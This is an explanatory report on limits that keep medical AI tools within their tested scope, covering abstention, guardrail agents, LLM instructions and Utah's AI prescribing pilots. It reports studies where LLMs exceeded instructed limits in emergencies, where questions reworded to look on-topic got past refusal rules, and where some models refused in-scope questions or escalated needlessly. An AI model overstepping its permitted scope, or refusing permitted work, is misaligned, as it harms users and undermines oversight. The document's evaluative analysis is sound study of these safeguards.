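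Input locks could help with the photograph she takes in week three. Before analysing a picture, the app could require her to enter whether the patient has started treatment, and refuse to continue if the answer is yes. This would stop her from using a model tested on untreated patients to check on a treated one. The lock would work only if she answered honestly, and a hurried user might quickly learn which answer lets her continue.

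### Withholding uncertain answers

Abstention means that a tool withholds an answer when its confidence is low. Researchers also call it selective prediction. They usually judge it by two figures:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

error among answered cases = wrong answers shown / cases answered

Suppose a tool answers 1,000 cases and gets 120 wrong, an error rate of 12%. Its maker then sets it to withhold the 200 answers with the lowest confidence, which include 80 of the errors. Coverage falls to 80%, and the remaining 800 answers contain 40 errors, an error rate of 5%.

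The 5% leaves out the 200 patients whose answers the tool withheld, who still need a decision. The tool would have been wrong about 80 of them, or 40%. If clinicians deciding alone are wrong about 30% of these patients, they make 60 errors, and total errors fall from 120 to 100. At 45%, they make 90 errors, and the total rises to 130. Assuming that clinicians accept every answer they see, abstention reduces total errors only if they are wrong about less than 40% of the withheld cases.

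Researchers often estimate this benefit by simulation. They collect clinicians' decisions without AI and assume that clinicians would make the same decisions after being told the AI had abstained. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine.

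The clinicians read cases adapted from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they decided whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing, and whether to give the standard treatment for each (antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, respectively). A patient could have all three conditions or none. The AI model scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100 but gave no advice on treatment. The experiment therefore also shows how a purely diagnostic output can affect treatment.

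Every clinician completed three cases without AI and then six with it. Three of those six included at least one prediction that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful, usually because it was wrong. 125 clinicians saw every prediction. For the other 134, the software hid the potentially harmful predictions and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that a hidden prediction did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

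The table shows how clinicians did on the predictions that the software hid or would have hidden.

| | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Harmful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

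Wrong predictions clearly made treatment worse, an example of automation bias. When the AI abstained instead of showing them, clinicians recovered some of the lost accuracy, reaching 55%, which was not significantly different from the original 62%. Unneeded treatments fell almost to their original level. But clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments when the AI abstained, compared with 31% when they worked alone, a statistically significant difference.

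Abstention did no better at preventing missed treatments than showing the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a missed treatment may be more dangerous than an unneeded one in acute respiratory failure. They suggest that clinicians may have taken a blank as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that a blank did not mean this. Or the conditions that the AI scored may have come to mind more easily than those it left blank.

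Clinicians who had never used a decision support tool seemed to react more strongly to abstention. Their rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with abstention than when they worked alone, compared with 2 points higher for those who had used one. Seeing wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. Hiding the predictions restored 13 of the 18 points for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but only 2 of the 10 for physicians. The study was too small to test these differences formally, and the clinicians with AI experience were also more likely to be older, male and physicians.

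The experiment favored abstention in one way. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the software hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real tool would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. On the other hand, the cases without AI always came first. Clinicians who were tired by the later cases may have prescribed less, which could account for part of the rise in missed treatments in both groups. The clinicians also responded to written cases in an online survey.

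Even perfect abstention would do little to prevent a shift from diagnosis to treatment. In week three, the app could correctly diagnose leprosy with high confidence, and its answer would pass the confidence test but wouldn't show the nurse whether to stop the drugs. If the app did abstain, the experiment suggests that she might take the blank to mean that nothing was wrong.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

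A model's confidence can be high even for a photograph unlike any in its training data, as the vitiligo example showed. A maker can add a separate check that measures how closely a new photograph resembles the training photographs and withholds the answer if the resemblance is too weak.

One simple check uses the sum of the exponentials of the scores, which the softmax formula discards. In the earlier example, a photograph with scores of 2, 1 and 0 got the same percentages as one with scores of −8, −9 and −10, but the sum is 11.11 for the first and about 0.0005 for the second. If the maker sets a minimum sum of 1, the app will answer for the first photograph and report the second as unfamiliar.

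Raising the minimum total catches more unfamiliar photographs but also rejects more ordinary ones, perhaps because they were taken with a new phone camera or in poor light. A high total also does not guarantee that the patient's disease is on the list, since a patch of vitiligo that looks very much like leprosy could score well enough to pass.

The check's main weakness against scope creep is that it covers the photograph but not the question. Suppose the nurse takes one clear picture of a typical leprosy patch and asks first which disease it is, then which dose to give. The picture is equally familiar both times, so the check lets both requests through, although the developers tested the app only on the first.

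A check for unfamiliar photographs may also miss one taken during treatment. If the patch is fading, it may resemble a mild untreated case. Even a red, sore patch could pass, because leprosy reactions can also occur before treatment and the training photographs may include some. The check might catch an unusual complication, but only if it looked unusual. These conclusions are inferred from how the method works, not from findings in clinics. A study of such a detector would normally report how many unfamiliar pictures it caught, which wouldn't show whether it could stop the tool from being used for a new purpose on pictures that look familiar.

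### Instructions for language models

An LLM receives the user's question as text, so its maker can try to limit the task directly. The easiest way is to give the model instructions before every conversation, for example about which subjects it may discuss and how to handle other requests.

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep the LLMs GPT-4 and Llama-3 within the FDA's limits for software that doesn't count as a medical device. The models were allowed to support a health professional's decisions but not to give specific directives, especially in emergencies. The researchers then asked about hypothetical patients in five fields of medicine, repeating each scenario five times.

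In their final answers about preventive care, both models stayed within the limits set by their instructions. In emergencies such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction, every GPT-4 response and about half of Llama-3's suggested specific diagnoses or treatments. Longer instructions, with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance, made no difference overall. The models usually didn't have to be tricked into breaking the limits.

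The advice was clinically appropriate. Some of it, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for trained clinicians, but some was what a bystander should do, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. Withholding that bystander advice might have complied with the model's instructions but harmed the patient. The study is therefore better evidence that instructions are unreliable than that the resulting advice was dangerous.

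In an interview for Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Weissman says it is very hard to keep LLMs focused on an approved use. He suggests that developers could build in stronger constraints, as many already have to stop their models from infringing copyright or giving dangerous information.

Weissman and colleagues tested 2024 versions of the two models, and nobody appears to have published a retest on current versions, which may well follow instructions better. Two later studies addressed related questions but did not repeat the experiment.

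*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a series of narrow jobs, including medical scheduling. It measured how often the models answered questions within the job and refused questions outside it. The outside questions came from a general knowledge exam, so most had nothing to do with the job.

| Model | Answered questions within its job | Refused plain questions outside it | Refused disguised questions outside it |
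|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | nearly 100% | 70% | 4% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 74% | 94% | 18% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | nearly 100% | 76% |

In the English tests, the first three models wrongly answered an average of 12% of undisguised questions outside their job. When the researchers reworded the questions to look as if they belonged to the job, the figure rose to 83%. (Lei and colleagues give 71% for the disguised questions, but this seems to be the increase rather than the rate.) Mistral wrongly answered the fewest disguised questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered. Adding a reminder of the model's own rules helped considerably, and Llama-3.3 improved by 41%.

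A nurse's question about a dose can look like it belongs, even though she isn't trying to disguise it, because it concerns the same patient and disease as the question before it. An exam question about algebra is obviously out of place. Models would therefore probably reject treatment questions less reliably than the plain questions in this test. The benchmark includes no treatment questions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

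The other study, *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to management. In it, 73 skin cancer patients in the US practised a 14-step care procedure on a mock wound, with a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated. Of the 160 questions that needed an answer, 67 (42%) depended on information the written procedure couldn't supply, such as whether the patient was holding the tape or whether a dressing covered the wound.

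The researchers then put the patients' questions to seven LLMs. Given only the conversation, the models made errors in 68% of responses on average. Adding the full procedure and a clinical handout lowered this to 55%, and even the best model made errors on 39% of questions. The procedure also caused 35 responses to move on to a later step before anything showed that the patient had finished the current one, a problem it removed from only 7 responses.

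Bali and colleagues repeated the test on six current models, with explicit instructions to avoid the errors found earlier. Errors became less common but did not disappear. An instruction not to assume that a step is complete doesn't give the model the information it needs to determine whether it is. The same would be true of the nurse's third question, since she may not have mentioned everything that matters about the sore patch. The error rates should be read with some caution because an LLM did most of the grading, and unresponsive answers counted as errors along with incorrect ones, so many of the errors would have harmed nobody.

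### A second model and a physician

A maker can have a second model check each answer before the user sees it, rather than rely on the LLM to follow its instructions. Google combined such a check with a doctor's approval in guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of its research system AMIE described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025).

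The system interviews a patient by text but is not supposed to give individual medical advice. The researchers define such advice as a diagnosis for that patient or a recommendation suited to their needs, including drugs, tests, referrals and lifestyle changes. One LLM agent conducts the interview. A guardrail agent screens each reply and, if it finds advice, rewrites the reply up to three times. After the interview, another agent writes a note with a proposed diagnosis, a management plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician edits these and decides whether to send the message or follow up with the patient directly.

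If the nurse's app worked this way, it could record her questions about drugs and doses and still produce treatment advice, but a physician would have to approve the advice before it reached her. The physician would have the authority to reject it, and probably more of the knowledge needed to do so.

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. They asked 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants to conduct the same interviews under the same restriction. The actors had instructions to raise concerns and ask questions, including about their diagnosis. When one asked whether it could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities at that point.

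| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Interviews that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |

This result is much better than what instructions alone achieved in emergencies, although the two studies are not directly comparable. Six of g-AMIE's 60 interviews still contained something that might have been advice. This kind of limit has to work on every reply, so longer interviews give it more chances to fail. If failures are independent, a guardrail that misses advice in only 1% of replies will fail at least once in about 12% of 13-reply interviews.

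The 90% figure is also uncertain because only one evaluator rated each interview, and people disagree about what counts as advice. Three raters had earlier judged 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations and agreed on 80% of them. One borderline case was g-AMIE's suggestion that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

A different definition could make a guardrail look more successful without changing much for the user. Under the scoring rules of *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health AI that patients use directly, software may give guidance on a patient's own medication if it presents the guidance as education. It may say "your provider may recommend" but not "take X instead of Y". A nurse could read the permitted wording as a direct instruction, particularly if she is the patient's provider.

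The physicians' review was a limited safeguard. They accepted g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent raters found that the edits improved the diagnoses in at most 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. The edits didn't significantly improve the management plans either, though the plans had more room for improvement. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, but its plans included on average only 38.5% of the recommended next steps, according to automated scoring. These results don't prove that the review was useless, because the reviewers and raters may have wanted different things from a note. The reviewers also consistently corrected details that the AI had made up.

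Reviewing took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. It didn't have to happen during the interview, so a doctor a day's travel away could do it. But the design still needs a doctor, and the study involved no real patients. The study also tested only first consultations, so it doesn't show whether the guardrail would hold if a patient came back after three weeks and asked whether to stop the tablets.

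### Limits on the task and limits on confidence

The designs differ most clearly in how they would handle the nurse's later questions. The table assumes that each limit works as intended.

| Design | What triggers it | She asks for a dose | She photographs the patch in week three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Display on the screen, or use outside stated limits | She can ignore it | She can ignore it |
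| Output lock | Any output outside the permitted list | Blocks the answer | Still allows a disease name |
| Input lock | Patients or data outside set limits | No effect if the patient is within the limits | Stops the analysis, if she enters that treatment has begun |
| Abstention | Low confidence | No effect if confidence is high | No effect if the patch clearly looks like leprosy |
| Unfamiliar-input detection | A photograph unlike the training data | No effect | Works only if the patch looks unusual |
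| LLM instructions | The content of the request | Declines to answer | Declines if she asks about stopping treatment |
| Guardrail agent and physician | Advice in the draft reply | Holds the answer for approval | Holds the answer for approval |

Output locks, LLM instructions and guardrail agents limit which tasks the tool performs, and input locks limit which patients it accepts. Abstention and unfamiliar-input detection limit answers only when confidence is low or the input is unfamiliar. They can make a diagnostic tool more accurate, but they don't restrict what people do with a confident diagnosis. They might even encourage scope creep, because people may trust a tool's answers more if it withholds uncertain ones.

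## Which limits can be set around the tool?

Makers decide which limits go into the software, but professional bodies, clinics and governments can also limit how people use it. They can write guidance, train users, sort uses by risk, license a tool for certain tasks or require a referral when something goes wrong. Most of these limits are still proposals. The best-documented exception is a scheme in Utah that lets AI renew prescriptions. Its published data cover how often physicians agreed with the software but don't include how patients fared.

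### Guidance and training

British health professionals follow codes of conduct set by their regulators. In *Clinicians and AI use*, Smith, Downer and Ives (2023) argue that these codes give little help with AI because they were written for clinicians who work with either passive tools or human colleagues, and an AI system that proposes a treatment is neither. They want regulators, professional bodies and unions to agree on one set of guidance for all clinical professions before anyone relies on training.

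They also consider a much stricter rule, under which only clinicians with proven knowledge of a specialty could use AI recommendations in it. This would keep out users who can't judge the advice, but it would also take skin apps away from nurses without dermatology training, who need them most.

Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, surveyed 42 people, including 19 patients and 13 health professionals, about a draft of such guidance. One of the draft's 15 items was that professionals should use an AI only for its designed purpose. Twenty-eight respondents rated this essential and eight rated it important, but the written comments were more divided. Some respondents thought the rule might stifle innovation, and one pointed out that doctors already prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss. Another suggested allowing new uses with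 ethical approval. Others wanted no exceptions, because the designed use is the one most likely to have been evaluated.

The ratings and the comments don't really conflict, since people can think a rule is essential and still want a procedure for exceptions.

Slightly more respondents (38 of 42) supported the statement that professionals should use AI only within their own competence. The nurse with the leprosy app would find this rule easier to apply, because she knows she has never prescribed a leprosy drug but may not know what the app's developers tested. One respondent doubted that such a rule would work, because nothing stops less experienced people from using these systems, and they are unlikely to know the systems' limits.

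Smith and Ives describe the survey as a pilot and don't claim that it represents any wider group. The survey shows what respondents want in the guidance, but not whether clinicians would follow it.

Respondents also repeatedly asked for training. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline and colleagues, 2025) presents a syllabus from four professional societies. It recommends that users read a tool's labelling, know which use the FDA cleared, and understand that going beyond that use can produce inaccurate results. The syllabus doesn't cover how to teach this, and nobody appears to have tested whether people who learn it stay within a tool's scope. Reading the labelling may not help much either, because in van Leeuwen and colleagues' audit of European products, about four in five purpose statements didn't specify which patients the product was for.

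For *Bridging perspectives*, Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki (2026) interviewed four doctors and five AI experts in Finland, and both groups stressed that users need to know a tool's scope. One of the experts called getting everyone trained "fundamental and really difficult". A doctor said AI experts were unable to teach "what exactly AI does and does not do", and another recalled a company that left testing and implementation to the hospital, without support. Nine interviews can't show how common these problems are.

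The Pakistani trial provides some indirect evidence, since errors in ChatGPT's recommendations lowered physicians' scores despite their training in AI. It had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat. A tool's scope should also be easier to teach than the ability to spot subtle errors. A trainer could tell the nurse in one sentence that the developers had only tested whether the app names the right disease. Nobody has tested whether she would act on that information months later, with a patient waiting and no one else to ask.

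### Tiers of use

Another option is to sort uses by risk and attach conditions to each level. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) proposes a traffic-light framework for clinicians.

| Zone | Examples | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Drafting patient leaflets, summarising charts, brainstorming possible diagnoses | Usual professional review |
| Yellow | Diagnostic suggestions, treatment pathway prompts, medication summaries | Local validation, human review, an explicit intended use, audit trails, error reporting |
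| Red | Autonomous diagnosis or prescribing, high-stakes decisions on unvalidated tools | Avoid without formal evidence and governance |

Diagnostic suggestions and treatment prompts are both rated yellow, so a tool's use can shift from one to the other without a change in rating. IMDRF's risk grid has the same weakness. But the nurse's app would fail the yellow conditions if someone applied them to each task separately. Nobody has validated the app for doses, so basing a dose on its answer arguably belongs in the red zone.

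Whether a use falls in the green or yellow zone depends on what the clinician does with the output. A list of possible diagnoses is green if it only helps a doctor think, but presumably yellow once the doctor bases a decision on it. Two clinicians could therefore put the same use in different zones. The framework is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested how consistently clinicians apply it or whether it changes what they do.

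### Licensing and the Utah pilots

A clinician's licence comes with a scope of practice, the tasks the law allows that profession to perform. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has called for a licensing framework for AI. Such a framework could cover what a tool actually does, whereas device law starts from what its maker claims. For example, a regulator could license the nurse's app to name skin diseases and penalise the maker if the app also recommended doses.

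Utah has something close to this, although it isn't a licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the field agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* adds that the arrangement is temporary relief from regulation and doesn't mean the state endorses the technology.

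In January 2026, the state began a 12-month pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions. Patients confirm their identity, name the drug and answer questions about their health and any side effects. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, according to ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*, a Dutch report. Injectable drugs and controlled substances such as opioids are excluded. The system can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

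This is a management task, but it isn't scope creep, because the agreement specified the task from the start and excluded closely related ones. The nurse's app has no such boundary between naming a drug, setting its dose and advising her to stop it.

The pilot is supposed to become less supervised in phases. At first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Later, physicians would review decisions only afterwards, but ICT&health reports that they must first approve 250 decisions for each category of drug. The pilot was still in its first phase in October 2026, according to Origo's Hungarian report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), so nobody has yet seen how the system performs without prior approval.

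The Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state hadn't consulted the board before the launch, and that Doctronic considers a routine refill a "lower risk patient encounter". The board replied, in effect, that a renewal is a new clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the state refused the request on the grounds that a physician was reviewing every refill. That is a good defence of the first phase but not of the later ones. The state later dropped two drugs from the list.

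The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. One goes beyond renewals by letting Nolla Health's app write a patient's first prescription. The app scores the severity of acne from photographs of the face and chooses among eight creams and other topical drugs. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), before supervision is reduced, the app's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and the app must not miss any "hard stops", cases where the patient shouldn't have the drug. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 400 weekly after the fact, and then check at least 10% each month, according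 to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

How strict a requirement of zero missed hard stops is depends on how many there are to miss. If 10 of the first 100 patients have one, an app that misses 25% of hard stops would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 10. The 95% target is limited too, because it measures agreement between the app and physicians, not whether patients' skin improves. Starting with acne creams limits the damage from both problems, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

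Critics worry that the limits will loosen. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford has used the phrase "scope creep" about the Doctronic pilot. She is concerned that once clinics or states have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first received. In Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, asks whether prescriptions will lead to diagnostic tests.

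In nine months, Utah extended what AI may do from prescription renewals to first prescriptions. The extension was for a different product, under a separate agreement with its own tests, and the state let the licensing board choose a physician to oversee Nolla's reviews. Utah made this change openly, whereas Mello describes a quiet change within one product. Holland & Knight note that the state can still penalise anything the new agreements don't cover, and that the agreements don't protect companies or clinicians from liability.

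### Rules for when to refer

Under a referral rule, staff stop relying on the tool and send the patient to a specialist after certain events, such as a complication, a change of dose or no improvement by a set date. A clinic could tell its staff to refer anyone whose skin gets worse during leprosy treatment. A nurse who saw this in week three would then know what to do without having to judge the app's answer. The rule would apply even if the app was highly confident. Abstention fails in that case because the app withholds an answer only when its confidence is low.

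Nobody appears to have published a test of such a rule for a diagnostic tool. The closest example is Doctronic's system, which passes a case to a physician if information is missing, the patient may have side effects or more tests are needed. In the first five months, it recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that is roughly 655 renewals that physicians agreed with, 65 for which they wanted more information, 193 appropriate escalations and 87 overly cautious ones.

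| | Physician saw no need for more | Physician wanted more information or agreed with the escalation |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| System escalated the case | 87 | 193 |

The physicians judged that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more than a simple renewal. The system escalated 193 of these (75%) and missed the other 65. The missed cases were not necessarily dangerous, and a physician caught them all in this phase, but such cases would go straight to the pharmacy if supervision ended. The 91% agreement would also fall short of the 95% that Nolla needs, although the two tasks are different.

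The true figure could be better or worse. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each case from the information the system had gathered, so they might have missed a side effect that its questions didn't cover. Reason, a magazine that favours the pilot, reports that the state is considering outside auditors. It also cites a study in which Doctronic's treatment plans agreed with clinicians' 99.2% of the time, but that study doesn't show whether the system can identify unsafe renewals.

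Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, objects in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash at renewal, a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. This is less of a problem if the software refers every patient with a rash instead of determining which rashes matter, because then nobody has to interpret the rash before a clinician sees it. Referring every rash leads to more unnecessary referrals, which Utah can handle more easily than a clinic a day's travel from the nearest dermatologist.

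### Watching for use out of scope

Guidance and referral rules work better if someone notices when people ignore them. Delegates at the MHRA's AI Airlock workshop suggested a system for reporting devices that people use outside their intended purpose. They compared it to vulnerability reporting, in which people who find a security flaw in software tell its maker or an authority. They also wanted manufacturers to look for signs of such use in their performance data and customer reviews.

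The delegates thought that lay users might not recognise when a product operates outside its purpose, so they proposed that the health system and outside clinicians act as "smoke detectors". For example, a dermatologist might notice that several patients from the same clinic arrive on unusual doses, and find out that an app had suggested those doses.

This would work least well where scope creep has gone furthest. If the nurse treats patients she used to refer, the dermatologist never sees them. Even a dermatologist who does see an odd dose can't trace it to an app unless someone has recorded that the app was used. Smith and Ives' draft guidance would help, because under it professionals should keep adequate records of their AI use. Of 42 respondents, 34 rated this item essential or important. One respondent warned that busy professionals will report problems only if the process is simple.

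For products that aren't medical devices, the delegates proposed a lighter scheme to clarify how each product is meant to work, without the full quality system legally required of devices. If makers also published "Disqualification Statements", a clinician who saw a wellness app recommend a dose could point to a public promise that the maker had broken, though the maker would mainly risk its reputation.

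Utah requires Doctronic to log every decision and report it to the state. Regulators therefore know how often people use the system and how often physicians disagree with it, without relying on anyone to notice a problem. But the log covers only what the system does, so it wouldn't include a patient asking a general-purpose chatbot whether to double the dose.

### When there is no specialist to refer to

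The main objection to all these limits is that they depend on someone else being able to take over. If the nurse refers the man with the sore patch and he can't afford the journey, he may get no treatment. If she isn't allowed to ask the app, she may ask ChatGPT instead, as the Kenyan health workers turned to Google. Cost matters in richer places too. According to HealthDay, Nolla's app costs about $5 a month and compounded medicines cost about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit.

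Suppose 100 patients develop a red, sore patch during treatment. If the clinic refers all of them, 40 make the journey and 60 go untreated. The dermatologist treats 36 of the 40 correctly and 4 wrongly. If the nurse follows the app instead, she treats all 100. If wrong treatment is no worse than none, referral is better only if the app's advice would be right for fewer than 36 patients. If each wrong treatment does half as much harm as a right one does good, referral has a net benefit of 36 − (4 × 0.5) = 34, and the app is better only if it is right for more than 56 patients.

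The objection is therefore right that a strict limit can do more harm than a mediocre tool. But nobody knows whether the nurse's app would be right for 20 patients or 80, because its developers never tested it on this question. Good advice is more valuable where specialists are scarce, but the shortage is not evidence that the app's advice is good.

Some limits would also cost less than sending everyone on a long journey. A clinic could refer patients to a specialist by photograph or telephone, which would reach more than the 40 who can travel. But someone would have to pay for the specialist's time, or messages might go unanswered, as some did in Kenya.

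In the longer term, developers can extend the tool's scope openly, one task at a time, with new validation for each. Google did this in its AMIE research when it tested the system again for treatment and follow-up, and Utah's agreements apply a similar idea to products that patients use. The maker of the nurse's app could start with the choice of drugs for leprosy without complications, where testing would mostly mean checking the app's answers against the standard guideline. Doses would be harder to test, because the test would need to include thin patients, children and people on other medicines, and pharmacists would need to judge the answers. Advice on when to stop treatment would be the hardest to test, because researchers would have to follow patients over months.

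Testing every new task could be slow and expensive. The Penda trial followed 9,691 patients and was still inconclusive about whether a tool built for management helped them. If every new task needed a trial of that size, makers of free apps for poor clinics would probably never extend them, and health workers would keep using untested advice. Utah requires less evidence where mistakes are less dangerous, and keeps physicians checking until the evidence arrives. That seems reasonable for acne creams. Leprosy reactions can permanently damage nerves, so advice on stopping the drugs should pass a much stricter test. Until it does, the nurse will still need someone to call.
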